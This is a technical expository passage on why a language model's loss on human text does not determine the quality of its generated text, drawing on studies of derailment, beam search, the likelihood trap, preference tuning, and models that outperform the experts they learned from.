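The Redwood experiment started an argument about whether single tokens are the right unit for comparing people with models. One side argued that people do better than models when the comparison uses whole texts. An article written by a person is fairly probable under the true distribution of human articles, because that distribution consists of what people write. The best models of 2022 wrote long articles that became incoherent, which people almost never do. On this view, the fair test is whether a judge can tell a long text by a model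 from one by a person.

The other side replied that, by the chain rule, a model with a lower loss per token also gives whole human articles a higher probability, so switching from tokens to articles can't change who is ahead. Writing a convincing article is a different task from knowing how probable every article is. The proposed test is also flawed because it defines the right answer as whatever people produce, so no model could ever count as better than people. Even a single person would fail the test against the internet as a whole, because a judge who learned from experience would soon recognise that person's habits.

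The two sides were each right about a different quantity. The reply is about how well the model predicts human text, which is what the loss measures. The original argument is about how well a predictor that knew the true probabilities of human text would predict the model's text. Nobody knows those probabilities, so nobody can calculate the second quantity. Another language model could stand in for the ideal predictor, but if it also failed to detect lost threads, it would rate the model's text too favourably. Even so, it is easy to construct a case in which the loss is excellent and the text is awful.

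Take a good model g, and build a new model m that decides at the start of each document what to do. With probability 0.01 it writes the document as g would, and with probability 0.99 it writes random tokens. For any document x,

m(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 noise(x) ≥ 0.01 g(x)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

surprise of x to m ≤ surprise of x to g + log 100

The noise can add at most the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6 nats, to the loss on a document of any length. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, about one thirty-fifth of the excess loss that the refitted scaling law leaves for Chinchilla. So m has nearly the same loss as g, even though 99 of every 100 documents it writes are gibberish. Lucas Theis and colleagues made this argument about image generators in 2015.

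The next-token probabilities show how this is possible. Suppose that the noise gives each of 50,000 tokens the same chance and that g gives the author's first token a probability of 0.135, a surprise of 2 nats. The new model's surprise at this token is 6.59 nats. After this token, the document is 68 times as likely to be the good kind as noise, because noise would rarely start with such a suitable token. After the second token, the odds are several hundred thousand to one. From then on, m makes almost exactly the same predictions as g, so nearly all of its 4.6 nats of extra loss comes from the first token. m therefore also writes well if a person supplies the opening sentence. It fails only when it has to start from nothing, which happens at one token in a thousand of the test.

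No real network behaves like this, but a model that spreads its nonsense more thinly is more realistic. Suppose a model samples from the true probabilities, except that at each position it has a 1% chance of producing a nonsense token instead. Every sensible token keeps 99% of its probability, so the excess loss is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. A 1,000-token text from this model contains ten nonsense tokens on average, and only about one such text in 23,000 contains none.

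### What a perfect judge could detect

A low loss limits how reliably anyone can tell the model's own text from human text, as long as the text is short. A judge who knows both the true probabilities p of human text and the model's probabilities q can calculate the odds that a person, rather than the model, wrote a given text. Each token adds log p − log q to the log of those odds. On human text, the average amount added per token is the excess loss. If the excess loss is 0.16 nats per token, the refitted estimate for Chinchilla, a judge who starts at even odds needs about 19 tokens of human text, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

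An inequality due to Mark Pinsker turns this into a limit on all judges. If a text has n tokens, the excess loss is d nats per token, and the two kinds of author are equally common, then no judge can be right more often than

1/2 + 1/2 × √(n d / 2)

Even a perfect judge needs at least 1 / (2d) tokens to be right 75% of the time, where d is the excess loss in nats per token. That minimum is 50 tokens at an excess loss of 0.01 and 500 at 0.001. Human judges, who know neither set of probabilities, will usually need more. Lowering the loss therefore makes a model's text harder to tell from human text, and a small enough excess loss makes a short passage nearly indistinguishable from it.

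The guarantee weakens as texts get longer, because the limit depends on n times d, the excess loss of the whole text. Once this reaches 2 nats, the formula allows a judge to be right every time. The model that mostly writes noise has an excess loss of up to 4.6 nats, so the inequality doesn't limit the judge's accuracy there, and a judge would recognise the noise at once.

The excess loss is an average over human text, but the judge may well be reading the model's text. If so, the evidence that a model wrote it grows by an average of log q − log p per token, taken over the tokens the model chooses. This average is the reverse divergence, Σ q log (q / p), and it can be far larger than the excess loss. The table uses the model that gives 1% to a nonsense token and varies how often people would write that token. The model divides the remaining probability among sensible tokens in the right proportions.

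| True probability of the nonsense | Excess loss (nats per token) | Reverse divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0100 | 0.0822 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0101 | 0.1512 |
| Never | 0.0101 | Infinite |

As the token becomes more absurd, the excess loss stays at about 0.01 nats, because authors write the token so rarely that the loss almost never includes the model's error on it. The reverse divergence, however, keeps growing. In the last row, a single nonsense token proves that no person wrote the text.

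Pretraining lowers the excess loss and not the reverse divergence because only the first can be estimated from a collection of human text. The training program takes text that people wrote and computes the model's probabilities for it. To estimate the reverse divergence, it would need the true human probabilities for text the model wrote, and no dataset contains those. Reward training gets around this by scoring the model's own output with a substitute for those probabilities. The excess loss rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to something people do write, but only slightly when it gives a little probability to things they never write. A model that can't match human text exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

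### How slips build up

So far we have assumed that a slip doesn't affect later tokens. In a real model, it stays in the context and affects everything that comes after it. Suppose a model is continuing a Wikipedia article about a river and, at a point where "kilometres" was almost certain, the sampling program happens to draw "cathedral". The model then has to continue an article about a river that is 300 cathedrals long. Few training documents resemble this one, so the model's probabilities are less accurate and more spread out. The wider spread makes another odd token more likely, which makes the context odder still.

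The loss doesn't reflect this under teacher forcing, because every context comes from a human author. The result by Braverman and colleagues mentioned earlier bounds the effect. If the divergence between the model and the true distribution is ε, the model's surprise at its own text at step t can differ from its loss by as much as ε + √(εt). The first term is the error from a single step, and the second is the error that builds up over many steps. This is an upper bound, so the actual difference may be smaller.

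Cao and colleagues looked at what happens in practice, and whether larger models solve the problem. They began with a deliberately crude model of derailment. A program has seen m tokens of training text and generates tokens at random from what it has seen. If it ever produces a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and from then on its choices are more random by a fixed amount. If q is the chance of derailing at each step and C is the added surprise after derailment, the average surprise at step t is

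H(t) = H(0) + [1 − (1 − q)^t] × C

which is close to H(0) + qtC as long as qt is small. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per step and an added surprise of 3 nats, the average is 0.29 nats above its starting level after 100 tokens, 1.18 after 500 and 1.90 after 1,000. At any one step, the danger is negligible. By the thousandth, 63% of texts have derailed.

More training data repeats some tokens that the program had seen only once, but it also introduces new rare ones. How much it helps depends on how quickly word frequencies fall with rank. In many collections, the frequency of the word with rank r roughly follows a power law, 1 / r^α. For an unlimited vocabulary with α above 1, the chance of producing a token seen only once falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. With a thousand times as much data, derailment becomes a tenth as frequent if α = 1.5, but only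 about half as frequent if α = 1.114.

Cao and colleagues measured those exponents for solutions to programming contests and for stories from an online writing forum. For Wikipedia, they measured 0.918. With that exponent, the formula predicts that derailment becomes slightly more common with more data, though the derivation doesn't strictly apply to exponents below 1.

They then tested 19 base models from four families, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For 5,000 texts of each kind, they gave each model 128 tokens of the human text, along with the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and had it continue by plain sampling up to 1,024 tokens. At each step, they compared the model's surprise on its own continuations with its loss on the human ones. As the text went on, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the surprise on the model's own text rose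 in every family and on all three kinds of text.

To see how model size affects the gap between the two averages, they fitted a power law to it. An exponent of −1 would mean that a model ten times as large has a gap one tenth the size, and an exponent of 0 would mean that model size makes no difference.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.089 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
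| Stories | −0.10 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Programs | −0.33 | About −0.2 | About −0.35 |

The match with the crude theory is better than one might expect, since these networks do far more than count words. But it rests on only three kinds of text, two of which have similar exponents, and Cao and colleagues call for more datasets before anyone relies on it. They also conclude that larger models accumulate errors in prose at about the same rate as smaller ones. This is clearly true of the older families but slightly overstated for the newer ones. An exponent of −0.13 shrinks the gap by nearly half between the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (72 billion), which is a modest improvement for 144 times as many parameters. The researchers suspect that the newer families benefited from a late stage of training on better and less varied text, but they can't check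 because the developers of three of the four families haven't published the details of their training data.

The slow improvement on prose may be why people still cut off unlikely tokens about as severely when sampling from large models as from small ones. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and found that similar temperatures closed the gap for models of different sizes.

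Lower temperature and instruction tuning both close the gap but raise the loss on human text, as the first section described. In the Qwen2.5 family, instruction tuning had a stronger effect in larger models, and the largest predicted their own text better than human text. Other families didn't show this pattern consistently. Ranking these systems by loss would put the unmodified base model first, even though it is the one whose long texts become incoherent.

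### Can a model keep its loss and stop drifting?

Ordinary temperature raises the loss partly because it acts on one token at a time and ignores what each token leads to. Suppose a model gives tokens A and B a probability of one half each. A has only one possible continuation, while B has 100 equally likely ones. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two tokens and rescales them, so A and B still have one half each. If the same temperature is applied to whole texts, the text that starts with A has a squared probability of 0.25. Each of the 100 texts that start with B has a probability of 0.005, which squares to 0.000025, so together they come to 0.0025. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 99%.

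Braverman and colleagues proved that a temperature on whole texts can match the two averages without raising the loss, but calculating it means adding up over every possible text. Cao and colleagues found an approximation that works token by token. It gives a candidate w a weight of

q(w)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × H(w))

where q(w) is the model's probability for w, and H(w) is the total surprise to be expected from the model's own continuation if it chooses w. The number a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 1, the example comes out as before. Token A has a weight of 0.25, and B has 0.25 divided by 100.

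At each step, the procedure sets a to the value that gives the lowest loss on human text. This guards against penalising every opening that leaves a story free to go in many directions. If B were the start of a good story with 100 good sequels, pushing it down to 1% would reduce variety without improving quality. But if authors continue with B half the time, a large a would raise the loss, so the chosen value will be small. The procedure can always set a to zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the loss can't end up higher than before.

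The proof assumes that some learning method can predict H(w) accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, each with its own set of sampled continuations. Even so, the proof shows that a model can, in principle, cover everything people write without drifting.

Until someone finds a practical version, plain sampling from a base model will often produce text that is more surprising to the model than human text is. Such text tends to be strange, contrary to the common idea that a base model produces a bland average of its training data. Lowering the temperature or post-training the model makes its text bland. Cao and colleagues confirm an earlier observation that text with too much surprise reads as incoherent and text with too little reads as repetitive. How readers rate text between these extremes is a separate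 question.

### A failure that begins in training

Errors build up in models that have learned each step fairly well. In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described a different failure, in which teacher forcing keeps the model from learning a crucial step at all. Their test case is a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end point. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must work out which arm leads to the end point. Every later step just follows the arm.

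During training, the model always sees the correct path so far. Given the correct first step, it can get all the others right by looking up which point is connected to the last one, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks learned this shortcut and then had nothing from which to learn the difficult first step. When they had to write the path themselves, the networks picked an arm at random.

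With five arms, such a model has a loss of log 5, or 1.61 nats, at the first step and almost none afterwards. Over a path of five steps, its loss averages 0.32 nats per step, and it predicts the last four steps correctly when it is given the first. When it has to generate the whole path itself, it produces the wrong one 80% of the time. Lowering the temperature would not help here, because the model gives all five arms the same probability, though it can keep a model from drifting off a path it has learned to find.

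## How judged quality changes with probability

Readers dislike text to which a language model assigns very low probability. But when researchers have searched for the most probable text a model can produce, they have often got empty output or endless repetition. Quality must therefore peak somewhere in between, and where it peaks depends on the kind of text and on who judges it.

### The most probable translation

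Translation is a good test because a translation has a definite purpose and researchers can compare it with a human one. Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most probable translation, since a likely first word can lead to unlikely later ones. Translation programs therefore tend to use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations, extends each by a token, and again keeps only the most probable. Beam search can still miss the most probable translation if its opening words have low probability.

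Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Adding a token to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it with an English-to-German model on 2,169 news sentences. In the table, BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

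| Search method | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the marker that ends a text. This was true for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Even with the strongest of the four models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, the empty translation was the most probable one for 25.8% of the sentences.

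Even a decent model can give a blank output a higher probability than a good translation. Suppose a good translation has 30 tokens with an average surprise of 0.5 nats per token. Its total surprise is 15 nats, a probability of about 1 in 3.3 million. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 100,000 at the very start, the blank is about 33 times as probable as the good translation. With 60 tokens, it is about 100 million times as probable, because each extra token lowers the probability of the translation but not of the blank. Yet plain sampling would produce a blank only about once in 100,000 sentences, and the probability given to the blank would add almost nothing to the loss.

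If one in 100,000 translations in the training data is missing, even a model that matches the data exactly gives a blank translation that same probability. Stahlberg and Byrne mention noisy training data as one of several causes that other researchers have proposed.

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring each one to be at least a quarter as long as the English sentence, but many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% of its length. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search, which finds the most probable translation, scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. Exact search takes so long that they could do this for only about half of the test set. Much of the loss in quality from choosing the most probable translation therefore comes from comparing texts of different lengths.

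A model's most probable translation can be a bad one. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence. An empty translation ranks first, and the best translation ranks tenth, behind several worse ones of similar length. In practice, developers had been relying on beam search failing to find the most probable translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, shows one model's BLEU score peaking when the search keeps ten partial translations. When the search keeps more, it finds more probable translations, but they are too short.

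### Repetition

A story or an article can continue in many more ways than a translation can, and searching for a probable continuation usually ends in repetition. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search continued with a study by researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, then repeated the university's name over and over. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the output ended immediately, much as the translation model produced blank translations.

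They also counted how many of 5,000 continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 0.28% of the human texts and 0.22% of the plain samples, compared with 29% of the beam search outputs and 74% of the greedy ones. The loops continue because each repetition of a phrase raises the model's probability of repeating it again.

A low perplexity can therefore be a sign of very bad text. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens twelve more times at the end of each passage. The average perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 412 to 4.8, and every passage's perplexity fell. In another test, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280, although a reader would hardly notice the change.

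Length also affects perplexity, even without repetition. In one of their passages, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately, but 61 when scored together, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. Someone who used low perplexity as a measure of quality would therefore judge the pair better written than either sentence alone.

Unlike loops, human text rarely stays highly predictable for many tokens in a row. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, which they saw as basic to language. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to say neither too little nor too much. If they are right, a model trained to predict one word at a time would favour bland wording however large it became. They call this explanation a conjecture, and their measurements don't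 test it. Even if writers didn't avoid the obvious, human text would almost never be the most probable text. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs.

### A coin tossed 100 times

In the second section's example of 20 coin flips, the most probable sequence, all heads, hardly ever came up. It is far rarer over 100 flips. The table gives the figures for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

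| Heads in 100 tosses | Surprise of one such sequence (nats) | Number of such sequences | Chance of getting this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.1 | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 70 | 63.2 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0% |
| 60 | 67.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 50 | 71.4 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |

All heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 97% of the time, the sequence has between 50 and 70 heads and a surprise between 63 and 72 nats, close to the entropy of 67.3 nats. Information theorists call the sequences with a surprise close to the entropy the typical set. As the sequence gets longer, this set contains more of the total probability, even if the difference per toss that counts as "close" shrinks.

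Whether the most probable text is also typical depends on its length. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads is both the most probable and the usual result of a single toss. For ten tosses, all heads is still the most probable sequence, but it comes up only about once in 165 tries. With 100 tosses, nobody will ever see it. Similarly, the most probable one-word answer to a question may be ordinary, while the most probable 500-word essay is unlike anything people write.

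The coin example involves no taste, prediction errors or attempt to be informative, so none of these is needed to explain why the most probable text is so rare. Its rarity doesn't make it bad either. If heads stands for the correct spelling of a difficult word, all heads is a flawless text like the one in the second section, and every reader would prefer it. If heads stands for the more common of two equally good phrases, all heads is a text that uses the more common phrase every time, and it will probably seem monotonous. A search for the most probable text removes both the mistakes and the variety, and readers have to judge whether the result is better overall.

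### Ratings by readers

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked readers to judge text over a wide range of probabilities. They had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue passages of web text. Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so short texts gained no advantage. A pool of 146 crowdworkers then rated 100 of the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

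Ratings rose with a continuation's probability until its total surprise under the model fell to about 58 nats, then declined as probability rose further. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu. The one with a surprise of 229 nats turns into invented names and stray letters. The one at 86 nats speculates sensibly about the company's excuses, and the one at 23 nats starts to repeat the opening of the complaint word for word.

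Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's plain samples are more probable than the point where judged quality peaks, so almost all of them fall in the range where more probable text is better. Only a search or a low temperature regularly produces text beyond the peak, where quality falls as probability rises.

The turning point works out to 1.94 nats per token. Holtzman and colleagues used a GPT-2 model of the same size to measure human web text and found an average of 2.52 nats per token. By these figures, the ratings peaked at text that was more predictable to the model than human text usually is. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used passages of different lengths and each point on the ratings curve averages only five continuations. The crowdworkers rated only the model's text, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred it to the human original.

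*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) puts the peak in a slightly different place and offers an explanation. According to its expected-information hypothesis, text seems human-like when its surprise is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much more surprise is hard to process, and text with much less gives the reader little new information. In the coin example, the hypothesis predicts that readers will prefer sequences with about 60 heads.

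To test this, they had a fine-tuned GPT-2 write stories and BART summarise news articles, using several ways of picking tokens for each. For every story prompt or article, they estimated the entropy by drawing 100 plain samples from the model and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Five people recruited online rated each text from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy. The ratings covered more than 3,000 texts.

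The surprise of the human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have far less surprise. Texts whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the entropy also had a significantly higher average rating than the rest. The pattern remained when Meister and colleagues divided surprise by text length, so blank and short texts can't fully explain it.

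Three things limit what we can conclude from this experiment. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprise well above the entropy, so the experiment provides little evidence about such texts. The texts with very low surprise came mainly from greedy decoding and beam search, which often produce loops, so readers may have disliked the loops rather than the low surprise itself. The sample had no texts whose surprise was low because a good editor had revised them. Finally, Meister and colleagues assume that text has to be human-like to be of high quality, which rules out any text that is better because it lacks the usual human faults.

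In the second section's example, writers choose the best of five words 60% of the time. Over 20 such positions, the surprise of their text averages 24.6 nats (the entropy), with a standard deviation of 3.9. A text with the best word every time has a surprise of 10.2 nats, which is 3.7 standard deviations below the entropy, so the hypothesis predicts that readers will find it unnatural. They surely won't if the worse words are misspellings. The hypothesis is plausible for stories, where most of the entropy comes from good alternatives, but not for text where most of it comes from mistakes.

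The raters also compared people with models directly, because the human text appeared in random order among the model's texts. The human text came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. In the remaining 37%, at least one model text did better. The models were small, but the comparison favored them because the human text had to beat a separate model text for each way of picking tokens. The human storytellers were also amateurs from an online writing forum, and the judges were not experts.

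### Models tuned on preferences

Everything so far concerns models that learned only to predict text, and the relation looks different once developers have tuned a model on people's preferences. Such tuning uses a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Let p(y) be the probability that the untuned model gives to an answer y, and r(y) the reward model's score for it. In theory, the ideal tuned model gives the answer the probability

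p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where β sets how closely the tuned model stays to the untuned one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) / β = log p₊(y) − log p(y) + log Z

If two answers are equally probable under the tuned model, the one that was less probable under the untuned model must have the higher reward, because the reward made up the difference. If it was ten times less probable, its reward is higher by 2.3β.

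In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) extended this to large collections of answers. In a large enough sample from the tuned model, the average of −log p₊(y) settles at the model's entropy, which is fixed. The average reward can then rise only if the average log probability under the untuned model falls. They checked this on a tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, generating two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of temperature and truncation. They then drew large collections at random from the answers for each combination. Across these collections, the average reward and the average log probability under the untuned model had a correlation of −0.93.

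Across single answers, the correlation was positive, at 0.38. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A garbled answer is both improbable and bad, so probability and reward tend to rise together across individual answers. In any large collection, the differences between good and bad answers average out, leaving the effect of the sampling settings. Under the formula, changing those settings trades probability against reward. A user choosing between two answers and a developer choosing a temperature could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

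The trade-off is limited evidence about readers' judgments, because the formula almost guarantees it and quality was measured with the same reward model that the developers used for tuning. At temperature 1, truncation lowered the average reward compared with plain sampling, whereas people who read GPT-2's text preferred truncated samples. Perhaps tuning had already removed most of the nonsense that truncation is meant to cut, or perhaps the reward model's scores differ from readers' judgments. The experiment had no human raters, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

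### Professional fiction

Preference tuning also makes a model's text more predictable to the model itself, and critics often complain that chatbots write in clichés. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) connects these two observations. The study covers 28 openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models, and models trained to reason before they answer. Its human baseline is unusually strong, consisting of short stories published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019 and stories skilled writers produced in workshops.

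In each test, a model received a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence by plain sampling, with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both sentences, and the author's was more surprising in every case, typically by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Sui calls this difference the uncertainty gap. The factor was always between 2.0 and 2.4 for base models, and the larger values came from models with further training. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction tuning increased the factor by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 8% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

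This way of measuring favours the model, because its own sentence consists of tokens that it has just drawn from its own probabilities. Sui therefore also reports how much the story so far helps to predict each sentence. For a sentence with n tokens, the formula is

context dependence = (1/n) × Σ [log P(token | story and sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)]

A high value means that the sentence follows closely from what came before. The models' sentences had higher values than the authors', so the models stayed closer to what the story had already set up. Sui treats this as the main evidence, arguing that the subtraction cancels the advantage a model has when scoring its own text.

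A check in the appendix casts doubt on both measures. Sui had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score sentences from four other tuned models as well as the human sentences. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Model that wrote the sentences | Human surprise ÷ model surprise, scored by the same model | The same, scored by Llama | Gap in context dependence, scored by the same model | The same, scored by Llama |
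|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 0.62 |

With an outside scorer, the professional sentences are only 2% to 14% more surprising than the models' sentences. Sui acknowledges that much of the original gap in surprise came from the models' familiarity with their own output. The gap in context dependence shrinks less, but still to between a fifth and a third of its original size, so the subtraction evidently doesn't remove the whole effect of that familiarity. The remaining gap is in the same direction for all four models and both sets of stories, but it might partly reflect habits that Llama shares with other tuned models.

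The figures for base models are also hard to reconcile with the drift described in the previous section. In those experiments, base models' own text was more surprising to them than human text, but in Sui's study it was less than half as surprising. One reason may be that Sui's models wrote only one sentence after a human opening, so errors had little chance to build up. Professional fiction is probably also less familiar to the models than web pages. Sui reports medians, which a few nonsense tokens hardly affect, while the earlier studies used averages. The study doesn't separate these possible explanations.

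Sui repeated the test with eight tuned models on student essays, news reports and amateur stories, again having each model score its own text. The human text was about three times as surprising as the model's in all three genres, so the difference in surprise isn't specific to fiction. Stories differed only in context dependence, where the gap between human and model text was about a quarter wider than for essays or news.

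There is only weak evidence on whether any of this makes the models' fiction worse. Sui scored the passages with a network instead of readers. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained the network on experts' choices between pairs of passages. More surprising sentences scored slightly higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model sentences. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank. Among the human sentences from *The New Yorker*, the correlation was close to zero.

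In about a third of the combinations of model and story collection, the score rose with surprise and then fell. For human sentences, the score peaked at about two standard deviations above their average surprise, which suggests that most sentences could be more surprising without lowering the score. The curve was shallow, though, and accounting for it explained less than 1% more of the variation.

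Sui's results and the ratings of GPT-2's text are compatible if quality peaks at some intermediate probability. Plain samples from GPT-2 are mostly less probable than that, so favouring likely tokens improves them. Tuned models already favour likely tokens much more, and pushing them further may take their text past the peak. But the judges also differed, since crowdworkers rated the text in the 2020 and 2022 experiments, while the scoring network in 2026 had learned from experts. Experts may have more patience with surprising prose, or may be more tired of familiar phrases. None of the three studies had experts and ordinary readers judge the same passages, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the judges.

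### One good text and many different ones

A complaint that chatbots all write alike can be true even if every one of their texts is good. "I don't know" is a perfectly reasonable reply in a conversation, as Zhang and colleagues observe, but a chatbot that gives it every time is useless. No rating of a single reply would reveal the problem. For this reason they score a way of writing by two quantities,

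G = Q + λH

where Q is the average rating of its texts, H is the entropy of the texts it produces, and λ is the value that the user places on variety. Suppose a low temperature gives an average rating of 4.0 and an entropy of 40 nats, and a high temperature gives 3.5 and 80 nats. The low temperature is better if λ is below 0.0125, and the high one is better if it is above. Someone who needs one accurate translation can set λ to zero. Someone who wants fifty ideas for a story can't.

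Some measures of quality combine readers' judgements with the model's probabilities without showing how much each contributes to the score. Holtzman and colleagues used one called HUSE, which trains a program to tell human text from model text using readers' judgement of how typical each text is and the probability the model gives it. The better the program does, the lower the score. Plain sampling scored 0.67 and nucleus sampling 0.97, but top-k sampling with k = 40 scored only 0.19. A model can score low even if readers like all its text, because the program can identify the text by its unusually high probability alone. Writing without any mistakes would also lower the score, because it would make the text easier to tell from human text.

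Zhang and colleagues compared methods of picking tokens at equal levels of variety, using more than 38,000 ratings of nearly 10,000 samples. When variety mattered most, all the methods did about equally well. When quality mattered most, nucleus sampling was rated highest. They also tested the method from the previous section that applies a temperature to whole texts to avoid the short-sightedness of ordinary temperature. To avoid the likelihood trap, they drew plain samples, threw out any that were more probable than the point where ratings start to fall, and kept the rest with a chance that increased with their probability. Even then, selecting texts by their total probability did poorly against methods that choose one token at a time.

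## How favouring likely choices can beat every author in the data

Readers' ratings depend on who the readers are, which makes it hard to tell whether a model writes better than the people it learned from. Chess doesn't have this problem, because every game has a result and a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. If a model learns only to predict the moves of weak players and then plays at a much higher rating than any of them, it has outdone its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built such models and worked out when this can happen. (This is a different Zhang from the one in the previous section.)

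### Why exact imitation earns only the average

The theory starts with k authors, called experts even if they are beginners. In a context x, such as a chess position or an unfinished sentence, expert i makes the choice y with probability f_i(y | x). A reward r(x, y) scores each choice by a standard outside the model. The quality of an expert is the average reward over the contexts of a test:

R(f_i) = average over x of Σ f_i(y | x) × r(x, y)

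where the sum runs over all possible choices y. Suppose that an expert picked at random, with equal chances, supplies the choice for each context in the training data. The true probability of a choice is then the average of the experts' probabilities, which is called their mixture:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f_1(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

A model with no excess loss gives every choice exactly this probability. The theory assumes such a model, so it leaves out the errors of real networks. A model "transcends" its experts if its average reward is higher than the best expert's.

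Proposition 1 is that an exact model can't do this when it samples at temperature 1. The formula for R only multiplies probabilities by fixed rewards and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)]

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it. If three experts make the right choice 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model makes it 60% of the time. More training wouldn't help, because this model already predicts as well as possible. (The proof needs the equal chances. If experts write more about what they know best, an exact model can beat them all.)

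Proposition 1 covers single choices, but it also holds for whole games if the model sees all the earlier moves. Suppose one player always plays the opening perfectly and ruins the ending, another does the reverse, and a win requires both phases to be played well. Each player loses every game. A model that sees only the current position imitates the right player half the time in each phase, so it wins a quarter of its games. Only the first player plays a perfect opening, so a model that also sees the earlier moves predicts a ruined ending after one and, like both players, loses every game.

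### Low temperature as a vote

Greedy decoding takes the choice with the highest probability in the mixture. If each expert always makes the same choice in a given context, a choice's probability is the share of experts who make it, so greedy decoding picks the choice with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though it is strictly a plurality vote, since a choice can win with 40% if no other choice has more.

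Proposition 2 connects the vote to temperature. As the temperature falls, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so the model's average reward approaches that of the vote. If the vote beats the best expert by any margin, the model also beats that expert at every temperature below some level. The proposition doesn't establish whether the vote beats the best expert, which depends on the mistakes the experts make.

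*Transcendence* uses an unusual formula for temperature. Ordinary temperature τ gives a choice of probability p the weight p^(1/τ), which is the same as applying the softmax to (log p)/τ. The published formula applies the softmax to p/τ, so the weight is exp(p/τ). The table shows how each formula changes the probability of the more likely of two choices that start at 80% and 20%.

| Temperature | Ordinary formula | Formula in *Transcendence* |
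|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.8% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

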